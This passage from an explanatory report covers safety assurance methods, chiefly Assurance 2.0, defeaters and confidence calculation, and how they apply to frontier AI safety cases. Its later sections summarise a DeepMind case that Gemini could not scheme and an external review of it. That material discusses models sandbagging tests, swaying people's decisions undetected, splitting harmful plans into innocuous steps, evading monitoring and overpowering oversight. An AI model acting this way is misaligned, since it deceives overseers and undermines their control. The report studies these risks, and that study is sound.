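HSE's policy on uncertainty fits the problem better. HSE takes a precautionary approach when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur but nobody can estimate the risk confidently enough. That reason can be evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would come about, but a merely imaginable disaster does not qualify. Officials then construct credible scenarios and choose controls as if those could happen. For example, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. Engineers use design basis events similarly, planning for a severe case without first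 agreeing on its probability.

If no reliable control exists, HSE considers a ban. Britain prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control. HSE also says it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, in which a loss of liquid coolant could speed up the nuclear reaction. HSE prefers designs that avoid such a hazard to ones that depend on added safety equipment.

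Feakins and colleagues are right that engineers accept some chance of severe accidents, such as a release of radiation from a nuclear plant. ALARP helps them decide how far to reduce a risk once they have set limits on its probability and severity. Nobody has yet worked out how to set those limits for the worst outcomes that frontier AI safety researchers worry about.

### Tasks that are hard to check

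Guards could help set such limits, but they do not suit every task. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them where a result is hard to produce but easier to check. For example, a language model can write a formal description of a computer system. A conventional verification tool can then look for errors and return them to the model, which tries again until the description passes, so engineers do not need to know how the model produced it.

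The hospital could use a guard for part of its summarising tool. If the patient's record has a separate list of allergies, an ordinary program can check that each one appears in the summary. But if a doctor mentioned an allergy only in a long free-text note, the program may need AI to find it.

Open-ended tasks make this problem worse. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a user asks for a text to be rewritten. The user may be a non-native speaker who wants better English or a student who wants to disguise plagiarism, and the text alone may not show which. Checking a new strategy can also be as hard as devising one, because there may be no reliable way to predict its outcome.

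Developers often respond by building safeguards into the model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these can help but doubt that anyone can assure the benefit, because the safeguards depend on the same understanding of the situation as the answers they check. They prefer an external check by a different model, though they expect only weak assurance from it.

Human reviewers also have limits. People who supervise automated systems tend either to ignore them or to trust them completely, and a patient probably can't judge an AI's medical advice.

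Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards infeasible for future systems that match or exceed people at most tasks. They put more weight on resilience, society's ability to detect harm early and recover from it. But they concede that resilience does not directly apply to irreversible catastrophes, for which it can offer only early warnings and lessons from near misses.

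## How does Assurance 2.0 look for weak points in a safety argument?

Engineers who surround an AI component with guards and backups still have to argue that the whole system is safe, and that argument can contain mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a method for writing and challenging such arguments. Their main worry is confirmation bias, because people building a case for a system tend to interpret evidence in its favour. Outside reviewers can correct for this, but they usually examine a case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. Assurance 2.0 therefore requires developers to challenge each step as they write it.

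### Five building blocks

Assurance 2.0 builds on the CAE notation. In an ordinary CAE or GSN argument, writers may connect claims in any way that seems persuasive, but Bloomfield and Rushby allow only five kinds of step, which they call blocks.

The table applies them to the hospital's summarising tool, using invented figures. Suppose an ordinary program, the "checker", compares each summary with the patient's record and holds back any summary that leaves out an allergy.

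| Block | Claim | What supports it | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concretion: makes a vague claim precise | The tool is safe on the wards. | Every kind of serious error stays below its limit. | Patients and staff would accept these limits. |
| Decomposition: divides a claim into parts | Every kind of serious error stays below its limit. | Missing allergies, wrong doses and mixed-up patients each stay below their limits. | No other kind of error could do serious harm. |
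| Calculation: works out one number from others | At most one summary in 100,000 reaches a doctor with an allergy missing. | The model leaves out an allergy in at most one summary in 1,000, and the checker misses at most one omission in 100. | Every summary goes through the checker. |
| Substitution: swaps a claim for a related one | The checker misses at most one omission in 100. | The checker caught all 300 omissions in a test. | The test omissions are a random sample of those the model makes. |
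| Evidence incorporation: ties a claim to evidence | The checker caught all 300 omissions in a test. | The test log. | The testers used the installed version and judged each result correctly. |

Each row supports a claim in the row above it. The substitution relies on the rule that n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The argument would only cite that rule. Bloomfield and Rushby want specialists to write up and review such "theories" separately, so that other safety cases can reuse them and the main argument stays short enough to read.

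The side-claims are there to make each step deductive, meaning that if everything below a claim is true, the claim must be true as well. With a side-claim W and subclaims S₁ to Sₙ, the step has the form:

(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ) implies C

Without the side-claim, the decomposition would be inductive. Keeping three kinds of error rare suggests that the tool is safe, but a fourth kind might still hurt someone. Bloomfield and Rushby object to inductive steps because each one contains a doubt that nobody has named. They accept such steps in early drafts and where nothing better is possible, but the writer has to flag the gap, for instance with an unsupported claim that reads "something missing here".

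*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets three standards for a finished argument. It is valid if the claims fit together and each branch ends in evidence, a stated assumption or an accepted risk. It is sound if reviewers also find the reasons given for every step convincing. The highest standard, indefeasibility, comes from the philosophy of knowledge. It requires developers to have looked for objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision, and they can stop looking once they reach that point. Some doubts may remain, provided the developers have identified and deliberately accepted them.

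### Measurements and what they mean

The last two rows of the table separate a measurement from the conclusion drawn from it. In their short summary of the method, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby call these the measured claim, which states what the evidence is, and the useful claim, which states what that evidence means.

They illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.11 in the engine. The fuselage had the most holes, but that didn't mean it needed armour most, because the measurements covered only the aircraft that came back. Those aircraft had survived heavy damage to the fuselage, while aircraft with heavy damage to the engine had mostly not returned.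 The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where the returning aircraft had the fewest holes.

A developer could make the same mistake with a red-teaming exercise. The measured claim might be that the red team found nothing in two weeks. How well that supports the useful claim, that the model cannot help a novice make a toxin, depends on how good the red team is.

### Weighing the evidence

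Suppose the developer's belief in that useful claim (C) is 0.7 before the exercise. The evidence (E) is a clean result, meaning that the team reports no problem. If the claim is true, a clean result has a probability of 0.95, which leaves a 5% chance of a false alarm. Bayes' rule gives the developer's belief afterwards:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / [P(E | C) P(C) + P(E | not C) P(not C)]

How far belief rises now depends on P(E | not C), the chance that the team would report nothing even if the model could help a novice. For a weak team that chance might be 0.60, and belief rises only to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.180), or about 0.79. For a strong team it might be 0.05, and belief rises to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.015), or about 0.98.

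Bloomfield and Rushby measure the weight of evidence separately from belief, using formulas that philosophers call confirmation measures. The mathematician I. J. Good developed one of them from his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing:

Good = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published another in 1952:

KO = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] / [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

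Both measures are zero when the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and negative when the evidence counts against it. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure lies between −1 and 1. The table uses base-10 logarithms for Good's measure.

| | Weak red team | Strong red team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result if the claim is true | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a clean result if the claim is false | 0.60 | 0.05 |
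| Good's measure for a clean result | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Kemeny-Oppenheim measure for a clean result | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Belief after a clean result | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Belief after the team reports a problem | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The developer learns far more from a bad result from the weak team than from a clean one. A developer who considers only how well a clean result fits the claim will miss this, because the first row is the same for both teams.

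Repeating the exercise may not help. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence adds the most support when it would be unlikely given the first piece alone but likely if the claim is true. If the weak team tries the same prompts again, another clean result is almost certain, so belief in the claim stays near 0.79. A clean result from an equally weak team whose misses are independent of the first team's would raise it to about 0.85.

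Evidence can have a high weight and still leave a claim improbable. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result scores 1.0 on Good's measure, close to the strong red team's figure, yet a person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. Assessors therefore have to consider the belief in a claim as well as the weight of the evidence.

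Bloomfield and Rushby do not insist on numbers and think that asking the questions informally already helps. In one of their examples, engineers validated a test oracle, the means of judging whether test results are correct, against an earlier version of a system, but the requirements have since changed a little. An assessor who is asked how likely the same evidence would be if the oracle were now unsound has to give the evidence a weight of zero.

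They also set no general threshold for how much weight is enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests this is because the threshold depends on the use, including how critical the system is for safety. A bigger difficulty for red teaming is that the developer has to guess how often the team misses a capability the model has. It could estimate this better by giving the same team a model known to have the capability.

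### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded doubt about a claim, step or piece of evidence. It may begin as a note such as "I think there is something wrong here", which the developers then investigate and make more precise. Bloomfield and Rushby compare defeaters to hazards, since engineers should search an argument for flaws the way they search a system for what could go wrong.

Philosophers distinguish two main kinds of defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines a rebutting defeater as a reason to believe that a conclusion is false, and an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt it. For example, developers might claim that the checker misses at most one omission in 100. If ward staff find that it missed four of the last 50, they have a rebutting defeater. If a reviewer notices that the test used only allergies from the record's separate list, and none that a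 doctor had mentioned in a free-text note, the reviewer has an undercutting defeater, because the test no longer supports the claim, even though the claim may be true.

The use of these terms varies, even between works by the same people. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby used "undercutting" for evidence that is too weak or has a gap. Their later report uses it for an attack on a step in the argument and mentions a third term, "undermining", for an attack on evidence.

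In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) treat a claim as "unsupported" as soon as someone attaches a defeater to it, and the reviewer does not have to prove anything first. Every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, also becomes unsupported. The claim does not become "false", because a flaw in the reasons for a claim does not show that the claim is wrong.

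The developers can try to refute the defeater. In the hospital example, they might produce records showing that the test did include free-text notes. They keep the defeater and the answer in the file as commentary for later reviewers who have the same worry.

If the investigation instead confirms the doubt, the defeater is "sustained", and the developers have to change the argument, the system or both. They could have a nurse read the free-text notes, or they could narrow the claim to allergies on the list. After the change, they should be able to refute the defeater.

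The developers may also accept a sustained defeater as a residual risk, if it is small enough and they record why. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into three levels. A significant risk is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developers must remove or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it, so the developers have to keep count. Negligible risks stay below the threshold even when added together.

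### Starting from "the system is unsafe"

Some engineers use eliminative argumentation, which Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed for assurance. The system's developers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason why that claim might be true. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing scientific theories by eliminating the reasons they might be false.

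Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of a newly installed electric light. In the usual kind of argument, an electrician shows that the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. In the eliminative version, the electrician supposes that the light is faulty. A bad bulb, a bad switch or bad wiring would each be enough to cause the fault, so the electrician has to rule out all three.

Assurance 2.0 uses an "exact defeater", a claim that is the precise opposite of the one it attacks. Refuting the defeater establishes the original claim, because in classical logic "not unsafe" means the same as "safe".

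The light example also shows how a negative question can expose a vague claim. A reviewer might object that the bulb, switch and wiring work today but could fail next week. The claim that the light is "OK" doesn't specify a period, so the electrician has to add one.

Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of successful uses of eliminative argumentation, including one on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage, but they still prefer to argue for safety directly. Both approaches have the same weakness, since an electrician who forgets the fuse will leave it out whether listing what must work or what could fail.

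### Finding defeaters and keeping track of them

These rules cover what to do with a defeater once someone has raised it. Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for defeaters to a separate report, and the existing method still relies on people to think of them. Having only a few kinds of block helps, because reviewers can ask standard questions about each one. For every decomposition, for example, they can ask what it leaves out.

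Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a second team write a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. The second team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. A countercase resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues want regulators to read alongside a frontier AI safety case.

Gohar and Hunter (2025) complain in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* that the search for defeaters still has no structure. They sorted defeaters from real systems into seven broad categories, which engineers can use as a shared starting point.

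A year later, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, turned to how engineers record defeaters. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for a good record. Their proposed card arranges the information under six questions. For the hospital's checker, a card might read:

- **Who:** A pharmacist and a software tester raised the doubt.
- **What:** Their review of the test data showed that the checker's test covered only allergies from the record's separate list.
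- **When:** They found this while reviewing version 2, before any ward used it.
- **Where:** It affects the checker, for patients whose allergy appears only in a free-text note.
- **Why:** Doctors sometimes record an allergy only in a note, and missing one could kill a patient.
- **How:** A nurse reads the notes of each new patient. The nurse may still overlook an allergy. The hospital will reopen the card if the supplier updates the model.

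The last entry is the most useful for products built on someone else's model. Developers may correctly refute a defeater in March, but a model update in June could make their answer wrong. A card that lists a trigger for review gives the hospital a chance to notice, even if the people who wrote the card have left.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a developer could raise and refute many trivial defeaters to look diligent. The cards may also make this easier to spot, because each one has to state how severe its defeater is. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format in two case studies and leave user studies to later work, so nobody yet knows whether it helps reviewers catch more mistakes.

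### How doubts add up

Bloomfield and Rushby also offer a way to calculate confidence in a whole case. Suppose a claim rests on five subclaims, and the developers are 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in the claim is the product:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A more cautious method adds the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. It does not assume independence, and gives a lower bound:

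1 − (5 × 0.05) = 0.75

The step also needs a side-claim. If the developers are 95% confident in that too, the product falls to 0.74 and the sum of doubts gives 0.70. To be 95% confident in the top claim, they would need to be about 99.2% confident in each of the six claims below it.

Calculated confidence falls sharply in larger arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim with three subclaims and a side-claim, each held with 99% confidence, which gives 96% confidence in the claim. With four levels of such steps, confidence falls below 10% if they multiply the probabilities and to zero if they add up the doubts. Yet real aircraft, with far longer arguments, have an excellent safety record. They say the calculation is very conservative. For example, it ignores how an aircraft's control system corrects a brief error a fraction of a second later.

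### Can anyone trust the numbers?

The calculation depends only on the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the argument, so deleting some of them raises the result. Suppose the hospital is 95% confident in each of the three subclaims of its decomposition, and in the side-claim that no other kind of error could do serious harm. The product of these four confidence levels is 0.81. Dropping the side-claim would raise it to 0.86, even though the argument would be worse.

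Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) acknowledge this in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. They reply that the shortened argument would no longer be deductive, so reviewers should reject it before anyone calculates anything, but this works only if a reviewer notices the gap.

They also report a broader challenge from Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who examined twelve published methods for putting a number on confidence in an assurance case. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or similar ways of combining evidence, and two used something else. Graydon and Holloway changed the inventors' own examples and found that every method could produce implausible results.

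Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that those methods failed because they assessed an argument's soundness and the confidence it deserves at the same time. Assurance 2.0 assesses soundness first and calculates confidence only for arguments that pass. The diagnosis is plausible, but they have not tested it. In 2024 they had yet to try Graydon and Holloway's examples on their own method, though they intended to.

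For now, they say that the absolute values "carry little significance" and recommend using the numbers to compare parts of an argument and to decide where more work would help most. In the example with five subclaims, lowering confidence in the side-claim alone from 95% to 80% cuts the product from 0.74 to 0.62, so the developers would do well to work on the side-claim first.

However, another part of their work needs an absolute number. Their explanation of how aircraft makers can justify a tiny failure rate starts from high confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, and it gives useful results only if that confidence is above 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it may be hard to reach that figure by calculation, and expect experts to judge the case as a whole instead. The most important number therefore comes from expert judgement. Decades of safe flying give some reason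 to trust that judgement in aviation, but developers of frontier AI have no comparable record.

### Does deduction only move the doubt?

The decomposition in the hospital's argument is deductive only because of its side-claim that no other kind of error could do serious harm. Nobody can deduce that side-claim, so Bloomfield and Rushby would support it with evidence that a competent team had carried out an accepted form of hazard analysis, though such a team can still overlook a hazard. They admit that developers who base a safety argument on a list of hazards are, in effect, saying that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

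They also call the premises "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, so the conclusion can be no more certain than that. They call this style of reasoning Natural Language Deductivism, a name that began as a critic's put-down and that they say they have adopted "with pride".

So a deductive step does move the doubt into the premises, but this has some value because a reviewer can challenge a written premise more easily than an unwritten assumption. The reviewer who asked whether the test omissions were a random sample had a written side-claim to challenge.

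A writer can make any step deductive by choosing a strong enough side-claim. A developer could argue that the red team found nothing, add the side-claim that the team would have found any dangerous capability, and conclude that the model has none. This argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the side-claim is true. A reader who sees a valid diagram may trust it more than they should. Assurance 2.0 guards against this by weighing evidence and searching for defeaters, though Bloomfield and Rushby say that the best way to raise and manage defeaters still needs evaluation.

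### Is indefeasibility attainable for a learned system?

Bloomfield and Rushby designed the method mainly for conventional systems, such as flight controls, and they treat AI in separate papers. They think an assurance case can only set out reasons that designers built into the system. They warn that finding such reasons may be infeasible for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

Their alternative is to trust the learned component as little as possible, for example by relying on a guard. Engineers could perhaps make an indefeasible claim about the program that checks a summary against the allergy list, but not about the model's handling of free-text notes.

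Developers probably cannot list a language model's remaining weaknesses as residual risks and still call the case indefeasible. They would have to show that the total risk is tolerable, which requires keeping count of the minor risks, and a language model probably has far more rare faults than anyone can list.

People also keep finding new jailbreaks, and a reviewer can easily imagine another, so a claim that a model's safeguards will resist every attempt to get round them is unlikely to be indefeasible. Developers could instead make a narrower claim, such as that the safeguards resist a list of known attacks. They might be able to defend that claim against any credible objection, but it would provide little assurance against new attacks.

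## What happened when Assurance 2.0 was applied to frontier AI safety cases?

Three studies have applied Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI. One calculated confidence in an argument about cyberattacks, another reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, and the most recent examined whether the people who approve a system understand its safety case.

### Confidence in a claim about cyber risk

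In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025), Stephen Barrett and five colleagues asked how much confidence a decision-maker could place in an inability argument. They used the AI Security Institute's template for cyberattack risk, whose top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk".

Confidence in this claim is different from the risk itself, and the researchers compare that confidence to the reliability of a weather forecaster. A developer can therefore make a bold claim, such as that there is no cyber risk, and have little confidence in it, or make a weaker claim that is easier to support, such as that the probability of damage above a certain sum is below some limit.

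The researchers worked out one branch of the template in detail, using invented figures. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that does not exist yet, so this branch relies on the developer noticing new attacks after release and taking the model offline within seven days. Three things have to happen, with no delay between them:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day.
- The developer revises the safety case in light of the attack.
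- The developer takes the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false.

The branch also includes the claim that seven days is soon enough, because no new kind of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection. This assumes that AI-assisted attacks will be no more damaging than earlier ones, which is much of what the safety case has to establish.

For illustration, the researchers gave the three steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Even if every side-claim were certain, multiplying these would give a confidence of only 0.43, and subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 would give 0.30. To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, which has just seven components, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each.

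The researchers doubt that anyone could justify such figures for predictions like whether executives would really switch off a profitable model. They add that the requirement might be less strict if several different arguments supported the same claim.

The researchers also ran into a circular problem with monitoring. Attackers try to avoid detection, so some doubt about the monitoring will remain. Assurance 2.0 allows developers to accept this doubt only after assessing how likely and how severe the harm would be. But the template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee new kinds of attack, and for the same reason nobody can make that assessment convincingly. The researchers suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, but do not work out how.

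### A panel of simulated experts

Someone still has to estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the argument. Forecasters often use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The researchers replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. They assigned the copies 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and ran up to five rounds. The final estimate gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

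They tested this panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's users, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. However, its probabilities were also less extreme, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without telling likely events from unlikely ones. If 30 of the 100 events had happened, answering 30% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but of little use.

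The researchers then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to be sustained. Seven received between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. The eighth, the concern that a model might scheme to get around the fine-tuning that testers use, received 19%.

Ten runs gave similar results, and the researchers value this consistency because human experts often disagree. But copies of one model have the same training and make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The researchers suggest mixed panels of people and models, which could help.

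They also propose three rounds of challenge, first by the team that writes the safety case, then by colleagues elsewhere in the company, and finally by outsiders. Their checklist for challengers covers logical errors and common biases. For example, a word such as "uplift" may have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down, or a developer may pick an unusually hard test, which the model will probably fail, and then treat the failure as reassuring.

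Developers would choose which defeaters to investigate first by considering how likely each is to be sustained, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. The researchers recommend that people outside the company attack the safety case itself, as a red team attacks a system.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

A group of outsiders later did this to a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when the company used it internally. Their argument does not depend on the model being aligned. It has two premises:

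1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

If H stands for severe harm, S for stealth and A for awareness, the argument runs:

H implies (S and A); not (S and A); therefore not H.

The logic is valid, so the conclusion holds if the premises are true. To support the first premise, DeepMind's researchers compare the model with an employee. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable stealth. To support the second, they rely on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to do something forbidden and hide the evidence.

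*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the safety case separately to avoid influencing one another, then checked each step of the argument, looked for ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases. They praised the argument's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests.

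DeepMind's paper lacked some of the information the reviewers needed. It does not define "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. It also does not describe the full system, so they drew up a model of one with eleven components, including memory, tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. By their account, DeepMind had tested only one of the eleven, the language model.

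### The most serious doubts

The reviewers list twenty defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already identified. Several of the most serious ones dispute the premise that severe harm requires both abilities.

A model may not need much situational awareness if it gets the information it needs from its instructions, its memory or an employee. It may not need much stealth if it can carry out a harmful plan as a series of harmless-looking steps. One of the reviewers' scenarios requires neither. An engineer gives a coding agent access to the settings of a live system, the agent proposes a plausible change, a colleague approves it, and parts of Google Cloud fail. The reviewers consider this moderately plausible without extra safeguards.

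They also dispute the claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cite the CrowdStrike outage and a 2012 accident at the trading firm Knight Capital, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. Faulty software at Knight sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

The Knight loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which weakens the example. Both events were accidents, and although most of DeepMind's paper is about scheming, its top claim is that a misaligned model "could not cause severe harm", by any route. The reviewers understood this breadth to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, accidents that got past oversight count against the claim.

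Relying on oversight is itself a problem because an AI can act faster than the people watching it and produce more than they can read. DeepMind had acknowledged such differences but, according to the reviewers, did not say who would check the model's work or who could stop it. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. An argument that depends on oversight is also closer to a control argument than to an inability argument, which is what DeepMind called its own.

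The evidence that Gemini lacked the two abilities was weaker than the number of tests suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They found that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two counted weakly against it.

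A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test. A model aware enough to recognise a test of situational awareness could fail it and so appear unaware. By Bayes' rule, sandbagging makes a reassuring result more likely when the claim that the model is unaware is false, so the result is weaker evidence for that claim. DeepMind had listed this possibility but gave no reason to rule it out.

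The reviewers conclude that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do what these tasks required, but only weakly support the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

They also question how long the conclusion could hold. DeepMind meant the safety case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months. But planning ahead and understanding a situation also make a model more useful, so DeepMind was working to build some of the abilities it had said were missing in its safety case.

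The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or intended it only as research, though the company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it. They applied the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if the work was exploratory, and said that the safety case's gaps reflect the state of the field. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The review records no reply to the criticisms.

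### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. This is less certain, they argue, when people work under time pressure or use AI to produce the documents. They propose two further documents, based on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding.

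An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is sufficient for a particular decision. Its writers begin with an Assurance 2.0 case and then consider four questions:

- **Internal coherence:** Do the parts of the argument fit together and withstand challenge?
- **Tethering:** What evidence connects the argument to the facts?
- **Felicitous falsehoods:** Which simplifications are untrue but "true enough" to be helpful, like a physicist's frictionless surface?
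- **External coherence:** Does the argument agree with what people know in related fields, and can the writers explain any differences?

The writers also check whether they have made the argument look coherent by leaving out awkward facts or drawing the system's boundary too narrowly.

In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker has to demonstrate five abilities for each of these. The table gives examples of the tests that Barrett and colleagues devised for a fictional robotics company.

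| Ability | What the decision-maker should be able to do | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Work out how the AI could cause harm, with the safety case closed |
| Explain | Put the argument in their own words | Write a page about the risks for a production-line worker |
| Predict | Say what would follow from a change | Predict the effect of an unapproved model update |
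| Challenge | Find weak points | Find errors that an expert has planted in an analysis |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

Decision-makers may rely on someone else's understanding if they explain why that trust is justified. They also keep a register of what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, a hospital manager approving the summarising tool would not need to know how the neural network works, but would need to know whether the allergy test included free-text notes.

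### The RobotCorp trial

A team of four tried Assurance 2.0 for twelve weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played the safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories. The company's chief executive wants programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

The team's top claim was that, over three months, the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million. They allotted half of this risk to human malice and a quarter each to the agent's mistakes and to scheming, so the limit for scheming was 1 in 40,000. To stay within it, they proposed checks on the agent's code and physical restrictions on the robots.

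The analysis changed the team's decision. They first considered using Gemini throughout the company, but could not make a convincing case and limited it to product developers. They then asked whether to pay for more safety work, instead of whether to deploy the agent. Barrett and colleagues count this change as their main finding, because the search for gaps in understanding had improved the design as well as the paperwork. But the change also made the decision less critical, and so the case easier to make. The team did not compare the cost of the extra work with the expected gain in productivity.

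The team also checked external coherence by comparing their case with British government guidance on insider threats, and found that they had not considered whether the agent might manipulate employees. In their search for felicitous falsehoods, they examined four assumptions from DeepMind's safety case, including that AI stealth resembles human stealth. None qualified as "true enough", so three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

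Nobody took the tests of understanding, so the trial cannot show whether the tests distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who only sound as if they do. According to the summary, the team devised tests for every ability, but the test of revising the safety argument did not yet exist. Decision-makers would mark their own answers on several of the other tests.

Preparing the statements still exposed gaps. The decision depended on the figure of 1 in 10,000, but the register for the decision recorded no understanding of how the team had arrived at it. This was because nobody had derived the figure, as the team's list of defeaters shows.

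### No safety case for the component

RobotCorp's team had hoped to treat Gemini as a bought-in component and use DeepMind's safety case to support their own. This failed partly because DeepMind's argument covered use inside Google and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. The argument also addressed only severe harm, and the reviewers' $1 billion threshold was 100 times RobotCorp's limit. Many of the argument's defeaters were also unresolved.

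Barrett and colleagues conclude that frontier AI developers do not currently provide safety cases that customers can use in this way. They base this on their work with one company's safety case and report no survey of developers. They consider the lack of such safety cases a major structural problem because millions of businesses may build on the same models.

They want developers, like suppliers of car and railway parts, to state the conditions under which their product is safe and what the buyer must do. Developers would also describe how the model can fail and publish test results that help customers judge how capable an adversary it could be. This information would apply to a particular version of the model. The supplier of the hospital's language model, for example, might report how often the model omits details from long records and require new tests after every update.

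An inability argument that did not rely on oversight would be the easiest to pass on to customers. But Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to stop working for the most capable models, citing the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's models showed when they broke into Hugging Face. An argument that a model is safe anywhere because it is aligned would also work for customers, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Customers therefore have to write their own control arguments, usually with less information about the model than its developer has.

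### A stress test on a book about extinction

Barrett and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger and more uncertain question. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence built with current techniques would cause human extinction, and they call for an international treaty against it. The team reduced the argument to four claims, all of which must hold:

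- Current techniques can produce superintelligence.
- Its goals would not be compatible with human survival.
- It could overpower human oversight.
- People would get no second chance after the first lethal failure.

Setting the argument out in this way revealed that the treaty's supporters also have to show that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must act now. Barrett and colleagues say the book argues both points far less fully and leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing weaker AI.

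The kind of evidence changes too. Engineers can test an existing machine, and for a new design of a familiar kind they can study its predecessors. A superintelligence has no predecessor, so the evidence is mostly theory and analogy, and a reviewer can assess only the reasoning. It is also harder to justify trusting experts, because nobody has experience with such a system.

The team's handling of simplifications is less convincing. They classify the assumption that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning will seek power as "true enough". Physicists who assume a frictionless surface know how far real surfaces depart from it, but people still dispute whether such AI systems would seek power at all, and calling the assumption a useful simplification does not settle that dispute. The team also had no time to write a Personal Understanding Statement, so the exercise shows that the concepts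 fit the book's argument but not that they would help a head of government decide.

### How much of this was due to the method?

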